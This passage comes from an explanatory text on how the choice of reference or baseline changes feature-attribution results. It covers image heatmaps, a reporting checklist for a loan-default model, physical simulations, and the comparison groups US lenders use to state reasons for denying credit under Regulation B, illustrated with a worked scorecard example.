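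Agreement is also weak evidence when the references are similar. A black image and a nearly black one will usually give similar heatmaps, and so will two slightly different blurs. Stiller and colleagues note that filling a region with zeros is almost the same as filling it with the sample's mean if the field averages about zero, as their heat fields do. Matching maps from these two fills would then count as only one piece of evidence.

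Grey, black and random pixels look different, but all three add hard edges, so if they give similar attributions for a region, the network may only be reacting to the edges. Adding an inpainted fill would test this better than adding five more colours, though inpainting has its own weaknesses.

*GRANITE* divides the space of inputs into regions where different explanations agree, rather than looking for agreement on parts of one picture. For a lender, this could show that the fill rule hardly matters for one group of applicants and matters a lot for another, which would be more useful than an average over all applicants. But the method chooses the regions for their agreement, so it would be sensible to check the agreement again on new cases.

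### The ten-item checklist

The checklist by Sarpong and Commey covers what a reader needs to reproduce and interpret an attribution. They illustrate it with a short report on a model that predicts loan defaults.

| Item | What to state | Their loan example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model, training data and explained output | boosted trees, probability of default for one record |
| 2 | Features, grouping and display | 14 columns |
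| 3 | Reference or reference distribution | 1,000 records from the training distribution |
| 4 | Value function or perturbation distribution | marginal fill |
| 5 | Path or sampling design | exact calculation for trees |
| 6 | Guarantees that hold and that fail | completeness and six others hold |
| 7 | Approximation error, seeds and uncertainty | no sampling error |
| 8 | Check against a randomised model or shuffled labels | scores change almost completely with random weights |
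| 9 | Tests of faithfulness and stability | infidelity of 0.012 |
| 10 | Known weaknesses in this setting | income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

*Infidelity* in item 9 is the average squared error when the scores predict how random changes to the input will affect the output.

Items 2, 3 and 4 matter most for reference dependence. Item 2 covers the features and any processing of the scores before readers see them, including taking absolute values, clipping, smoothing and recolouring.

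Item 3 should include the range of pixel values for an image, and the source and number of samples for a distribution of references. Under item 4, Sarpong and Commey recommend using marginal fill by default for tables and discussing conditional fill when columns are linked by construction, such as income and the debt-to-income ratio.

Their loan example contains a small mistake. The tree calculation is exact for the 1,000 reference records, but another 1,000 records would give slightly different scores, so "no sampling error" is true only for that sample.

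In their view, dependence on the reference is a fault only if the researcher does not state the reference or presents the result as canonical, as though no other reference were possible. Otherwise they regard it as correct behaviour. This is right about the method, but a researcher can state the reference, avoid calling the result canonical, and still mislead readers by trying five references and showing only the most convincing map.

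None of the checklist's ten items requires a second reference, and the stability tests in item 9 change the input or add noise instead. A study could therefore follow the whole checklist without showing whether another reasonable reference would have moved the highlighted region. Adding the ranges and agreement measures to items 3 and 7 would fix this and take little space.

### Physical fields

For models of physical systems, some values cannot serve as a reference because they change the physics. In the porous-rock problem, the network's input is a map of permeability, which measures how easily fluid passes through each part of the rock. Setting a region's permeability to zero represents it as a solid barrier, so zero is not a neutral way to remove information about the region.

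Stiller and colleagues compared the zero reference with one that sets removed regions to the sample's own average. In the example they plot, the zero reference concentrated the scores in the cells around the explained point, where a barrier would stop the fluid from arriving. With the average as the reference, the whole field contributed. Across 30 test inputs with three explained points each, the two sets of scores had a median correlation of −0.24. In a second problem, where a chemical spreads through soil and some of it sticks to the grains, the median correlation was −0.02.

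Sampling noise is unlikely to explain these results. Integrated gradients and the long Shapley estimate are quite different calculations, yet their scores correlated at 0.95 or more with either reference, while the maps for the two references had nothing in common.

A benchmark score would not have revealed the sensitivity to the reference. The researchers measured how well the summed scores of the kept regions predicted the network's output when the reference filled the other regions. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, integrated gradients scored 0.95 for the rock with zeros as the reference and 0.99 with the average. For the soil, it scored about 1.00 with both. Each test used its own reference as the fill, so both sets of region scores could pass even though they were based on different comparisons.

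They advise researchers to report the reference together with the attribution. They recommend using an average as the reference when zero is not a permissible value, as for permeability or density, and near boundaries where zero would violate a physical condition. For heat, they consider zero a good reference because it means no heat.

Using each sample's own average as the reference has a drawback that their advice does not cover. Two samples then have different references, so a difference between their heatmaps may come from either the samples or the references. The average over the training set avoids this by giving every sample the same reference, and Stiller and colleagues use it for two problems with flow around an object. It also gives a typical field that respects the geometry.

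### Reasons for refusing credit

US lenders were choosing references long before attribution heatmaps existed. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles people who are refused credit to specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, explains how lenders may select those reasons.

For credit scoring systems, the commentary describes two acceptable methods. A lender may find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either of applicants whose total was "at or slightly above the minimum passing score" or of all applicants. Any other method is acceptable if its results are substantially similar to those of either one.

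These two references can lead to different reasons. Suppose a scorecard adds up points for three factors and the passing score is 60.

| Factor | Applicant | Average, barely passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 24 | 4 | 38 | 18 |
| Existing debt | 18 | 20 | 2 | 26 | 8 |
| Length of residence | 7 | 17 | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| **Total** | 45 | 61 | 16 | 75 | 30 |

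If the lender gives two reasons, comparing the applicant with people who barely passed yields length of residence and payment history, while comparing the applicant with all applicants yields payment history and existing debt. Length of residence is the main reason in the first notice and does not appear in the second, although the applicant, the scorecard and the decision are the same.

This can easily happen in practice, because people who barely pass often have a weakness that something else makes up for. In this example, they have poor payment histories but have lived at one address for a long time. An applicant with the same poor history and a short residence differs from them mostly in length of residence.

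Each shortfall is a Shapley score with the sign reversed, and the group is the background set. The scorecard is additive, so there are no interactions to divide among features, and completeness holds in both columns. The group that barely passed is similar to the decision-boundary reference that Morasso and colleagues recommend, except that it consists of real people.

Both lists of reasons are accurate, but the applicant cannot tell which comparison produced them. According to the CFPB, a notice may list "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. The commentary also prohibits lenders from leaving out any principal reason, yet which reasons are principal depends on the comparison group. Listing all three reasons would solve the problem here, but not for a model with 50 factors, since more than four reasons are unlikely to help, according to the commentary.

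These rules are harder to apply to models with interactions, because a factor in such a model has no separate number of points. A lender could compute Shapley values with one of the two groups as the background set, which would give the same shortfalls for an ordinary scorecard. Conditional fill would be risky, because it can give credit to a column that the model never uses, and the stated reasons must relate only to factors that the system scored. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists a 2022 circular on notices for decisions by complex algorithms as withdrawn on May 12, 2025.

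The 2026 revision of the regulation did not change the rules on selecting reasons. The summary of the CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, lists changes on disparate impact, discouraging applicants and special credit programs, but none on the statement of reasons. The changes took effect on July 21, 2026, while a lawsuit against them was pending, according to the National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor*.

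### One attribution, reported in full

A lender's internal report on this applicant could cover everything important in one paragraph. The sample sizes and the result of the repeats are invented.

The scorecard gave the applicant 45 points, 15 below the passing score, based on payment history, existing debt and length of residence. Each factor's attribution score is the applicant's points for that factor minus the average in a comparison group. Before computing any attribution scores, the lender chose two groups from last year's applicants: a random sample of 400 who had 60 to 62 points, and a random sample of 2,000 from all applicants. Against the first group, the scores for the three factors are −4, −2 and −10, which add up to −16, the applicant's total minus the group's average. Against the second group, they are −18, −8 and −4, which add up to −30. Drawing five new samples of each group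 changed no score by more than 0.8 points. All three factors count against the applicant in both comparisons, but their order depends on the group. The rank correlation is −0.5, and only payment history is in the top two both times (an overlap of 0.33). The notice gives all three factors as reasons. The scores describe how the scorecard awards points, and they are not evidence that a longer residence would make the applicant more likely to repay.
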